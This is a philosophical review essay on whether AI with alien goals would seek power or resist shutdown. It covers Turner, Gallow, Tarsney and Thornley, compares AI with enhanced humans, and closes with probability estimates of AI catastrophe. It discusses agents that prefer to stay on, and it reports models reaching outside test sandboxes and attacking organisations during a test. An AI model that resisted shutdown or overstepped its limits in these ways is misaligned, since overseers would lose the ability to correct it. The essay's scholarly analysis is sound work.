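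Bostrom's definition combines the claim that certain means would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" with the claim that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And an agent that does pursue money or power need not want much of it. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

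Instrumental convergence has a weak version, in which many agents have some tendency to seek means that are useful for their goals, and a strong version, in which many would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The fear of catastrophe depends on the strong version.

### A case with three outcomes

A small example shows where the weak version comes from. An agent can count sand, count shells or be switched off, and it has to stay on to do either kind of counting. We know nothing about its preferences, so we treat all six possible rankings of these outcomes as equally likely. Being switched off comes first in only two of them, so the agent has a two-in-three chance of preferring to stay on, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

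This result rests on several assumptions. The agent always acts on its ranking. It loses nothing by staying on, and can then choose freely between sand and shells. It cares only about the outcome, so it doesn't object to defying someone who wants to switch it off. Being off counts as a single outcome, and every ranking is equally likely. The table shows how the result changes with the number of outcomes and with some of these assumptions.

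| The case | Chance that the agent prefers to stay on |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes require staying on, and the agent can choose between them | 2 in 3 |
| Nine outcomes require staying on, and the agent can choose among them | 9 in 10 |
| Two outcomes require staying on, and a coin toss decides between them | 1 in 2 |
| Training makes being off the favourite 95% of the time | 1 in 20 |
| Training makes counting sand the favourite 95% of the time | at least 19 in 20 |

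With the coin toss, the agent compares being off with the average value of the other two outcomes. It stays on if being off is its last choice and switches off if being off is its first. If being off is its second choice, the decision depends on how strongly it feels about each outcome, and if those strengths are random, it stays on half the time. The agent's bias towards staying on in the original case came entirely from being able to choose later.

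The cases with training matter most in practice, because real AI systems do not have random preferences. Developers who train a system to stop when asked are trying to make it prefer shutdown to its other options in that situation. But reinforcement learning on long tasks could have the opposite effect, since a system can finish a task only while it is on. Training can therefore make resistance to shutdown rarer or more common than the two in three expected from random preferences.

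Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021, which Thorstad sets out in detail. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in the state itself, and *V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. A state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there whatever its rewards. Suppose the reward for each of our three outcomes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. The power of being off is then 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of being on, with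 the choice still to make, is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, under most ways of assigning the rewards. The idea is to swap rewards. If an agent likes being off best, exchanging its reward for being off with its reward for counting sand makes it want to stay on. Some agents that already wanted to stay on will still want to after the same swap, so agents that want to stay on outnumber those that want to be off. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents that want to stay on would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. That conjecture would make the wish to stay on a threat, but they did not prove it.

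### What follows if goals are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligence's desires would be random and asks how it would then behave. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. It would be no more likely to want to seize a power station than to want to leave it alone. Having the power station might be useful, but whether it is rational to pursue something also depends on the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but doesn't try to become one. And an agent whose only goal was to bring someone milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to amass resources.

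Gallow finds that even agents with random desires would lean towards acts with more predictable results, keeping their desires, and acts that leave them more choices later. The bias towards later choices explains the two-in-three result, but it is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it but gives it another turn if it survives. Suppose the game lasts at most ten turns and the agent is equally likely to adopt any plan. Ten of its eleven plans begin with pulling the trigger.

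A bias may also be too small to matter. Gallow points out that people choosing a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, an agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to do either.

Other philosophers challenge particular items on Bostrom's list. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item, but Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. If they are right, Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which judges every new goal by the paperclips it would produce, is only one kind of rational agent. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib,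 who doubts the claim about self-improvement because an AI system might avoid creating a more capable successor whose goals it could not control. Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the whole thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the main kinds of account supports a dangerous version.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, finds more truth in the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to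 choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Survival is usually an improvement of this kind, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, as if it were dead, but has other options too.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every possible position and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other two equally will choose the first position, because there it can rule out the outcome it hates. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because it can get that outcome with a chance of 3/5 instead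 of 1/2.

The exception is absolute power, or something close to it, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome. This would help almost any agent achieve its goals, so an agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to try, unless it already had good prospects or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. But if future AI systems live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power and trying to gain more power is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting their behavior.

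One agent's power need not reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping that another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different toppings and refused to defer to one another. Alien goals make an agent more likely to want something different from what people want, but it might still defer to them.

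### Whether real goals would resemble random ones

Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and Bales and colleagues criticise Gallow for assuming that they will be. The important question is whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have, and Gallow ends by asking for empirical work on it.

Thorstad argues that real goals will not be random in the way the theorems require. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swapped rankings that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

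He also shows that the theorem depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep. The agent can move freely among them but never leave. With eight kinds of sheep, our example would have ten outcomes, and an agent with random preferences would settle in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten. This damages the argument from the theorem to catastrophe whether or not agents would really behave this way. If they would, engineers could easily make AI systems harmless. If they would not, because any sensible agent would see that the dreams are nearly the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents will do.

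A later theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, takes training into account. They assume that training settles how an agent behaves in familiar situations, but that every set of rewards consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that on this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Real models apply what they have learned to new cases much better than that. Thorstad refutes the assumption that all consistent rewards are equally likely, but he does not show that the likely ones are safe. The model that became malicious after learning to write insecure code shows that models can also generalise in ways nobody wanted.

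Elliott Thornley's theorem is about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. Under several conditions, most of them standard in decision theory, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down similarly changes the agent's situation, because it is evidence that continuing may do harm, and it gives an agent that cares what people want a further reason to comply. Thorstad adds that his dog sometimes disobeys him but is not a danger to him.

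The comparison is reassuring only if the agent cares about harm to people or about what they ask. A paperclip maximiser asked to shut down would learn that people were about to stop it, and nothing in its goal would make it comply. Thorstad recognises that someone could assume AI systems will put no value on human welfare, but he calls this a strong premise that needs its own defence. The dispute about shutdown thus depends largely on what AI systems value after training.

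Informal arguments for the strong version have the same weakness. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody should fear it. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed this concern. In a famous example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

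That answer is weak evidence about motive, since ChatGPT has also encouraged a delusion after explaining why doing so is wrong. But Thorstad is right that no known case of an AI pursuing the wrong goal comes close to the scale needed for catastrophe. In one standard case, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

Engineers may also be able to remove some of the incentive to resist shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, and the agents still collected coins almost as well as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful, because they ignore good opportunities to continue working. Still, the experiment shows that agents can be competent without trying to prolong their own operation.

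### How single-minded and how different a mind must be

Another gap Grace identifies is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. Instrumental convergence is most worrying for an agent that always does whatever would best achieve its goal. No real agent can always do this, because no physical system can do all the necessary calculations. A thermostat steers towards a temperature, but it does not acquire resources to heat the room better. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because their designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. Businesses may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

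Heylighen objects that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to assume a mind with one overriding goal. A mind with many values, like the language models he describes, can still seek power, as people do, but each of its values may give it a reason to stop.

In 2022, Grace thought it possible that most demand would be for systems that merely transform inputs, such as image generators. Companies have since built many AI agents that pursue tasks over long periods, and Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations during a test show that an agent may find harmful ways to complete a task that its developers did not want. These agents are closer to one that would use any opportunity, anywhere, to serve a single end, but an agent that breaks into a computer to finish an exercise is still far from that.

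Whether a mind has reason to seek power also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. A chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess computers. Grace observes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so companies may have little reason to build systems with very distant goals. Still, gaining power might help a system achieve a goal that covers only a few years.

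A difference in values may also be too small to matter. People disagree with one another even after careful thought, so human values cover a range. An AI system whose values fell within that range might be no worse than a stranger in the same position. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks very wrong, but AI systems that learn faces from photographs make much smaller errors and almost never leave out the nose.

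This is a good reply to the idea that any error would be fatal. It is less helpful if a system learns to imitate good values while having others, and Grace acknowledges that such a system's goals could be almost anything. The comparison with faces also covers only pictures like those the system learned from. A very powerful mind could create situations unlike anything in its training, where two sets of values that had always led to the same actions might lead to different ones.

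### Whether it would have the means

A mind with a reason to disempower humanity would also need the ability to do it. Grace doubts that intelligence alone would be enough, because human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. An average person today can order drinks from across the oceans, though a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project included the mathematician John von Neumann but still took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, and a machine somewhat cleverer than him would not have done that work in an afternoon.

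Bales and colleagues describe two ways around this limit that do not require extreme intelligence. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become very numerous and have great power together if they cooperated. People might also hand over power, for example by letting AI systems control military drones. Grace agrees that AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, but adds that their power would partly depend on what people let them own and do.

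### The fear that this supports

These objections do not refute the weak version of instrumental convergence. An agent with a lasting goal, whether a charity or a paperclip maximiser, will often have some reason to keep operating and gain resources. That gives people a reason to watch how AI agents acquire access, money and influence, but it does not show that a mind with alien goals would try to take over.

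The strong version of the claim that alien goals would lead a mind to harm people does not hold for intelligent minds in general. It is plausible for a mind that pursues distant goals single-mindedly, gives little or no weight to people, and has a good chance of gaining near-total control at little risk to itself. Fear of building such a mind is warranted because nobody has shown that developers will reliably avoid it. People can influence whether an AI system gets such a chance at control without knowing what the system wants. If no system ever gets that chance, even one with thoroughly alien goals may do better by cooperating.

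## Whether enhanced humans would be a threat to other people

Enhanced humans would begin with human goals, not random ones. Many people still fear them, because humans with ordinary goals have often done terrible things to weaker people. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, predicted that a posthuman species would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter".

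Annas and colleagues think cloning would inevitably lead to attempts to make "better" children instead of copies. If those attempts succeeded, a new species or subspecies would emerge, and ordinary humans might attack the newcomers before the newcomers could kill or enslave them. Annas and colleagues call this potential for genocide predictable, and they drafted a treaty under which governments would outlaw any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately modified embryo. More recently, Kornienko (2025) asks again in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* whether genome editing could endanger our species.

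A war of this kind could start even if posthumans' goals were neither alien nor bad. Two groups that want only to be safe can end up fighting if each expects the other to attack. Predicting such a war could therefore help cause it, which is a reason to be careful about spreading the prediction but not to think it false.

### Why the tall do not enslave the short

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers both Annas and colleagues and the writers who fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading. The bioethicist Leon Kass, for example, suggests that turning a man into more than a man might be as dehumanising as turning him into a cockroach. He expects full mastery of human nature to leave people enfeebled and drugged into contentment, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that nature also gives people cancer and dementia, and that Huxley's citizens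 are not posthumans, since their society deliberately stunts most of them.

Bostrom responds to the fear that posthumans would endanger everyone else by pointing out that human societies always face the risk of one group enslaving or slaughtering another, and that they have laws and institutions to prevent it. These work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and talent. He also doubts that humanity would split in two. People would have different enhancements to different degrees, so their abilities would form a continuum that overlapped with those of unenhanced people. Groups that could win a fight also do not always start one. For example, the tallest ninety percent of the population do not gang up and kill the shortest tenth, although in principle they could.

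Coalitions of the strong have enslaved and slaughtered people many times, but tall people do not form such a coalition against short people because height matters little to them. They live among short people, their children may be short, and they would gain almost nothing from a massacre. Slave owners in the Americas, by contrast, set apart the people they enslaved by ancestry, profited enormously, and had the law on their side.

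Whether unenhanced people would be as safe as short people therefore depends on how enhancement spreads. The comparison with height would be good if many people got modest enhancements at about the same time, because enhanced people would then have unenhanced parents, spouses and friends, but poor if only the rich could afford enhancement and then married among themselves. The biologist Lee Silver, whom Annas and colleagues cite, thinks that parents' wish to give their children an advantage will eventually divide humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Annas and colleagues dismiss the hope of equal access as "pie in the sky", since by their figures fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care.

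Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that even radical enhancement would stop enhanced and unenhanced people from having children together. Ageless people might mostly marry one another, much as rich people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off completely. Blackford sees a more serious problem if humans and posthumans lost the spontaneous empathy that is common among humans now. Cooperation could then break down, and civil strife could follow. Much would depend on how radical and sudden the changes were.

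The comparison with height is less reassuring about AI systems. The tallest ninety percent are billions of people with separate plans, who would struggle to agree on anything. A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and if that model had a goal of its own, every copy might share it and expect the others to act on it. AI systems also have no human spouses or children, and no continuum of intermediate minds connects them to us. But two copies with opposing instructions might work against each other, since Claude Opus 4 served opposite causes in Anthropic's tests.

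Bostrom treats a being that could take over the planet, alone or in a small group, as a separate case. He says the being's creator would have to ensure in advance that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. His replies to Annas and colleagues concern gradual improvements to many people, so they offer no reason to dismiss the fear of a superintelligence.

### Whether enhanced people would count for more

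Enhanced people might also harm others because they believed they mattered more. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, warns that equality might be the first thing lost in attempts to improve human beings. He argues that liberal societies depend on the belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. He asks what rights people would claim if they altered that essence, and what rights they would have compared with everyone else.

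Bostrom replies that one group can gain moral status without another losing it. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and they could extend it to posthumans too. This answers the fear that recognising posthumans would lower our own status, but not the fear that posthumans would refuse to recognise ours.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks enhanced humans would have no good reason to deny other people equal moral status. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, explains that Buchanan regards personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it has crossed the threshold, and reasoning better does not raise a person's moral status further.

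Agar disagrees, because personhood might be a weaker kind of threshold, where differences within the human range don't affect moral status but a much larger one would. In the same way, a language school puts students of somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate class, but moves a student who improves enough up to the advanced one. Nobody can say what the higher status would consist in, but Agar thinks this is what we should expect if it depends on a mental ability we lack. As evidence that it exists, he points out that we already recognise three levels: rocks, which have no moral status, then sentient animals such as sheep, then persons. Since the ability to reason could rise far above ours, he thinks there is probably a fourth.

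Three cases are very few, and the pattern could end there. *Weak transhumanism* even mentions an argument, by J. Gray, that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status. Agar answers that more intelligent beings could settle the matter, and that we should defer to them as a weak student of mathematics defers to a strong one. But posthumans who concluded that posthumans matter more would be judging their own case, while a mathematician has no stake in whether 0.999… equals 1. Agar asks us to trust only sincere judges, which doesn't remove the problem because sincere people can also be partial.

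Agar argues that, if he is right about the fourth level, creating such "post-persons" would be wrong, even though he assumes that they would never treat us immorally. He thinks it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a town, but such emergencies are rare. Humans sacrifice animals far more often, merely for benefits such as food and medical knowledge. If post-persons stood to us as we stand to rhesus monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on us to cure their own diseases, and our close relation to them would make us ideal subjects. Ordinary people could not then fairly complain about the experiments, only about the earlier decision to create beings with a right to perform them.

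Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in the comparison with animals. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals exactly as they should, which might include compensating them for any harm. Animals might not be worse off in that world. Douglas adds that the value of the post-persons' own lives might outweigh even uncompensated harms. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them would harm the animals, but it is not obvious that the observer should refuse.

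Douglas shows that creating post-persons might be justified, but this doesn't mean ordinary people would have nothing to fear from them. The animals in his example would have good reason to be afraid if they could understand the observer's choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams would have allowed humans to take their own side even if the post-persons were right. The more likely danger, though, is that enhanced people would mistakenly believe they had a higher status. Many groups in history have believed themselves superior, and none had a status that entitled them to enslave anyone.

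According to Blackford, Agar approves of raising abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which would go far beyond the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. He objects mainly because of what the enhanced person would lose. Agar thinks some experiences and ways of life are valuable to members of one species but not to those of another, a view he calls species relativism. For example, people who could live for many centuries might become more afraid of death and less attached to those they now love.

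This part of Agar's case comes closest to a fear of alien goals, because it describes how a mind could start with human goals and lose them. Blackford objects that human values vary widely and may include a wish to escape human limits. But he agrees that radical enhancement would change the standards people later used to judge it. An enhanced man who said he no longer missed his family might be content even though they had lost him.

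### Human goals with more power

Enhanced people could also endanger others without any change in their goals. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Most people with a car could kill several others on any day they drive, but few drivers ever get a chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas English colonists had spread the disease by handing out infected blankets.

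Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which produces weapons as well as vaccines. Persson and Savulescu most fear what they call "Ultimate Harm", an act that would make worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Very few people would want to do this, but Persson and Savulescu think a huge population is bound to include some who want to cause large-scale harm.

A simple calculation shows why a few people matter so much. Suppose a million people each had the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently had a one in a million chance of using it. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

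1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup>

or about 63%. If enhancement made everyone half as likely to do it, the chance would still be about 39%. So if enhancement gave many more people such means, it could make people better on average and the world more dangerous.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, is more hopeful, arguing that the only reliable ways to make people morally better are upbringing, education and methods that improve thinking in general. Persson and Savulescu doubt that better thinking is enough, and want scientists to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They do not want to halt cognitive enhancement, since it might help scientists find these methods in time. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, adds that the usual objection to enhancement, that it harms everyone who goes without it, looks weak when it improves a person's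 motives. However, the few people who most need such a treatment might be the least willing to take it.

### Whether intelligence goes with cooperation

More intelligent people already treat others better in some ways, which makes Harris's view easier to accept. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) studied 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, who had taken an intelligence test for military service at about 18. It compared their scores with official records from later in their lives. A score one standard deviation higher, about 15 IQ points, was associated with a 41% higher probability of giving to charity, a 30% higher probability of voting and a 14% higher probability of having an eco-friendly car.

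Some of this could come from family background, so Elinder and Erixson also compared twins within 5,890 pairs. The figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%. These results are good evidence of a real connection within the normal range of intelligence. But the top category on the Swedish scale covered everyone with an IQ above 126, so they are a poor guide to minds far beyond that. Also, someone who gives to charity, votes and drives a clean car can still exploit people at work.

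Laboratory games are more informative about people who could gain by betraying someone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but they both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning and split them into two groups at the median score. The members of each group then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

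The higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates at first. The higher scorers then came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation among the lower scorers declined. But when the chance of another round was only 50%, so that an average game lasted two rounds, the two groups cooperated at similar rates. The more intelligent players seem to have been better at recognising when cooperation would benefit them, rather than kinder.

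Enhanced people would often deal with people less able than themselves, and the evidence about such encounters is less encouraging. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) found that mixed groups cooperated more overall than separated ones, but that players with higher IQs did worse in mixed groups than among themselves, which would give them a reason to keep apart. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in partners who were less able. In another game, where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

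The pattern also depends on the game. In *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, Mekvabishvili had people contribute to a common fund over 20 rounds. More intelligent participants gave less when everyone started with the same amount, but not when some started richer.

If enhanced people behaved like these players, they would be good partners as long as they expected to need other people again. The danger would come if they stopped needing others. An AI system with alien goals might cooperate on the same terms, so in this respect enhanced people's human origin protects others less than one might hope.

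### What enhancement can do in 2026

Existing technology cannot make anyone that independent. In embryo selection, doctors test the genes of several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation and implant the one with the best predicted result for some trait. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos for intelligence would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect was promising more than six. To gain 15 points, or one standard deviation, a family would need six generations (about 150 years) at 2.5 points a generation, or two to three generations at six points.

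Gene editing changes DNA directly, but works best on diseases with a single known genetic cause. In 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. In its main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so increasing it through gene editing would be far harder. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first known births from edited embryos in 2018, but he was trying to make the twins resistant to HIV, not more intelligent.

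Brain implants have mainly restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University described a woman with motor neurone disease who could communicate through an implant that decoded her attempts to speak. She reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation.

These results are valuable to patients and parents, but they are far from producing a posthuman. Blackford wrote in 2021 that our ability to imagine radical enhancement far exceeded our ability to bring it about, and that still seems right. Fear that enhanced humans will soon enslave the rest of us is out of proportion to what any of these methods can do.

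### Enhanced humans compared with AI

A child from a selected embryo would start much closer to human goals than an AI system. The child would have a human brain, human drives, a human upbringing and a combination of genes that might have occurred anyway, while an AI system has only what it learned from human writing. But more extensive enhancement would reduce this difference. If an implant did most of a person's thinking, the implant's goals might come from its training, and the reasons for fearing AI would apply to that person too.

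Enhancement is also slower than AI development. A selected child takes about twenty years to grow up, which gives families, schools and courts time to notice problems before the next generation arrives. AI models change within months. Anthropic took about five months to make its Mythos models far less likely to reach outside a test sandbox, but a change for the worse could happen just as fast.

Individual AI systems are easier to correct than individual people, as long as the systems are too weak to resist. Developers can retrain a model, go back to an earlier version or run the same test on a thousand copies. Nobody is allowed to do these things to a person, and someone with an edited gene might pass it on to their children. Bostrom observes that descendants could probably undo enhancements they disliked. That wouldn't correct the ones they wanted to keep. Society would have to rely on persuasion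 and law to deal with enhanced humans, but it would have much longer to adapt those methods.

Barnett and colleagues use the slow progress of genetic engineering to argue against the fear of AI. They write that many generations of genetic engineering could eventually produce people able to defeat everyone else, but that we would have more than one chance to make it safe, because problems would show up at earlier stages. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages. The comparison is fair, but a stage that lasts a generation leaves much more time to correct problems than one that lasts a few months.

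As Barnett and colleagues point out, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence. This is consistent with their fear of AI. They expect training to give AI strange goals, whereas a somewhat more intelligent human would keep the goals that human brains normally have. Yudkowsky has also suggested that such people might work out how to align AI, a problem he considers too hard for present researchers.

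Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparison with evolution limits how far they should trust enhanced humans. If human desires led to different results once people could invent contraception, they might do so again in a mind far more capable than ours. So although Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to welcome slightly cleverer people, they have much less reason to trust a posthuman.

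## How likely a catastrophe is, and how likely it must be to justify fear

Nobody yet knows how to make a posthuman, so fear of them can wait. Nearly all published estimates of how likely a catastrophe is concern AI. Most of them follow a chain of events that would end in disaster. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2025) instead starts from the ways humanity could survive.

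### Four ways to survive

They describe four routes:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific obstacles keep AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

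AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head saves everyone. The chance of disaster is the chance of tails on every toss:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed)

If each route has a 50% chance of failing when its turn comes, the chance that all four fail is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is one in ten thousand. Someone who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance of success, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40% gets a 21.6% chance that all four fail (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). Multiplication magnifies disagreement, so two people who differ ninefold about how likely each route is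 to fail differ 6,561-fold about how likely all four are to fail.

Cappelen and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more because every route to avoiding it looks difficult. A technical plateau would have to stop an industry with enormous money and talent, and there is little sign of one in systems that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A ban would need every country to agree, though each could gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to work for the few thousand years they consider, and even small risks add up over that time. A 0.1% annual risk of disaster becomes about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

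Their figure covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

### Routes that fail together

The 50% figures don't account for how the failure of one route can weaken another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, expects people to use AI to monitor AI, which works only if the monitoring systems are aligned. If alignment fails, these methods fail too. If they made up half of oversight's chance of success, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 0.5<sup>3</sup> × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If oversight could also work through a ban, and the three kinds of method count equally, only a third of its original chance remains once the other routes have failed, and the chance of destruction rises to about 10.4%.

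Grossi accepts the formula, which already allows for dependence by using conditional probabilities. The difficulty is what to put into it. Treating every unknown step as a coin toss sounds neutral, but the answer depends on how one divides up the steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe, also works with four numbers. They are the chances that transformative AI arrives (*p*<sub>1</sub>), that it takes over (*p*<sub>2</sub>), that it is then misaligned (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and that it resists correction even if it is well aligned (*p*<sub>4</sub>):

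p(doom) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>

With every probability set at 50%, this calculation gives 18.75%, three times the result from the survival stories. Thorstad found the same weakness in arguments that count an agent's possible outcomes.

The list of routes to survival may also be incomplete. In a commentary on the survival stories, Dung imagines many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, that stop one another from taking control. Humanity might then survive even though nobody was overseeing them. Overlooking a route to survival makes the danger look too large, so Dung treats an estimate built from survival stories as an upper bound. The traditional method may overlook routes to disaster, so he treats its estimate as a lower bound and recommends using both methods. If the lower bound exceeded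 the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in their reply to critics and are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth route, but they doubt they have overestimated the danger by much. They compare their list with the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be odd, they argue, if the friend stayed away for a reason nobody had thought of. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of a civilisation living alongside superintelligence.

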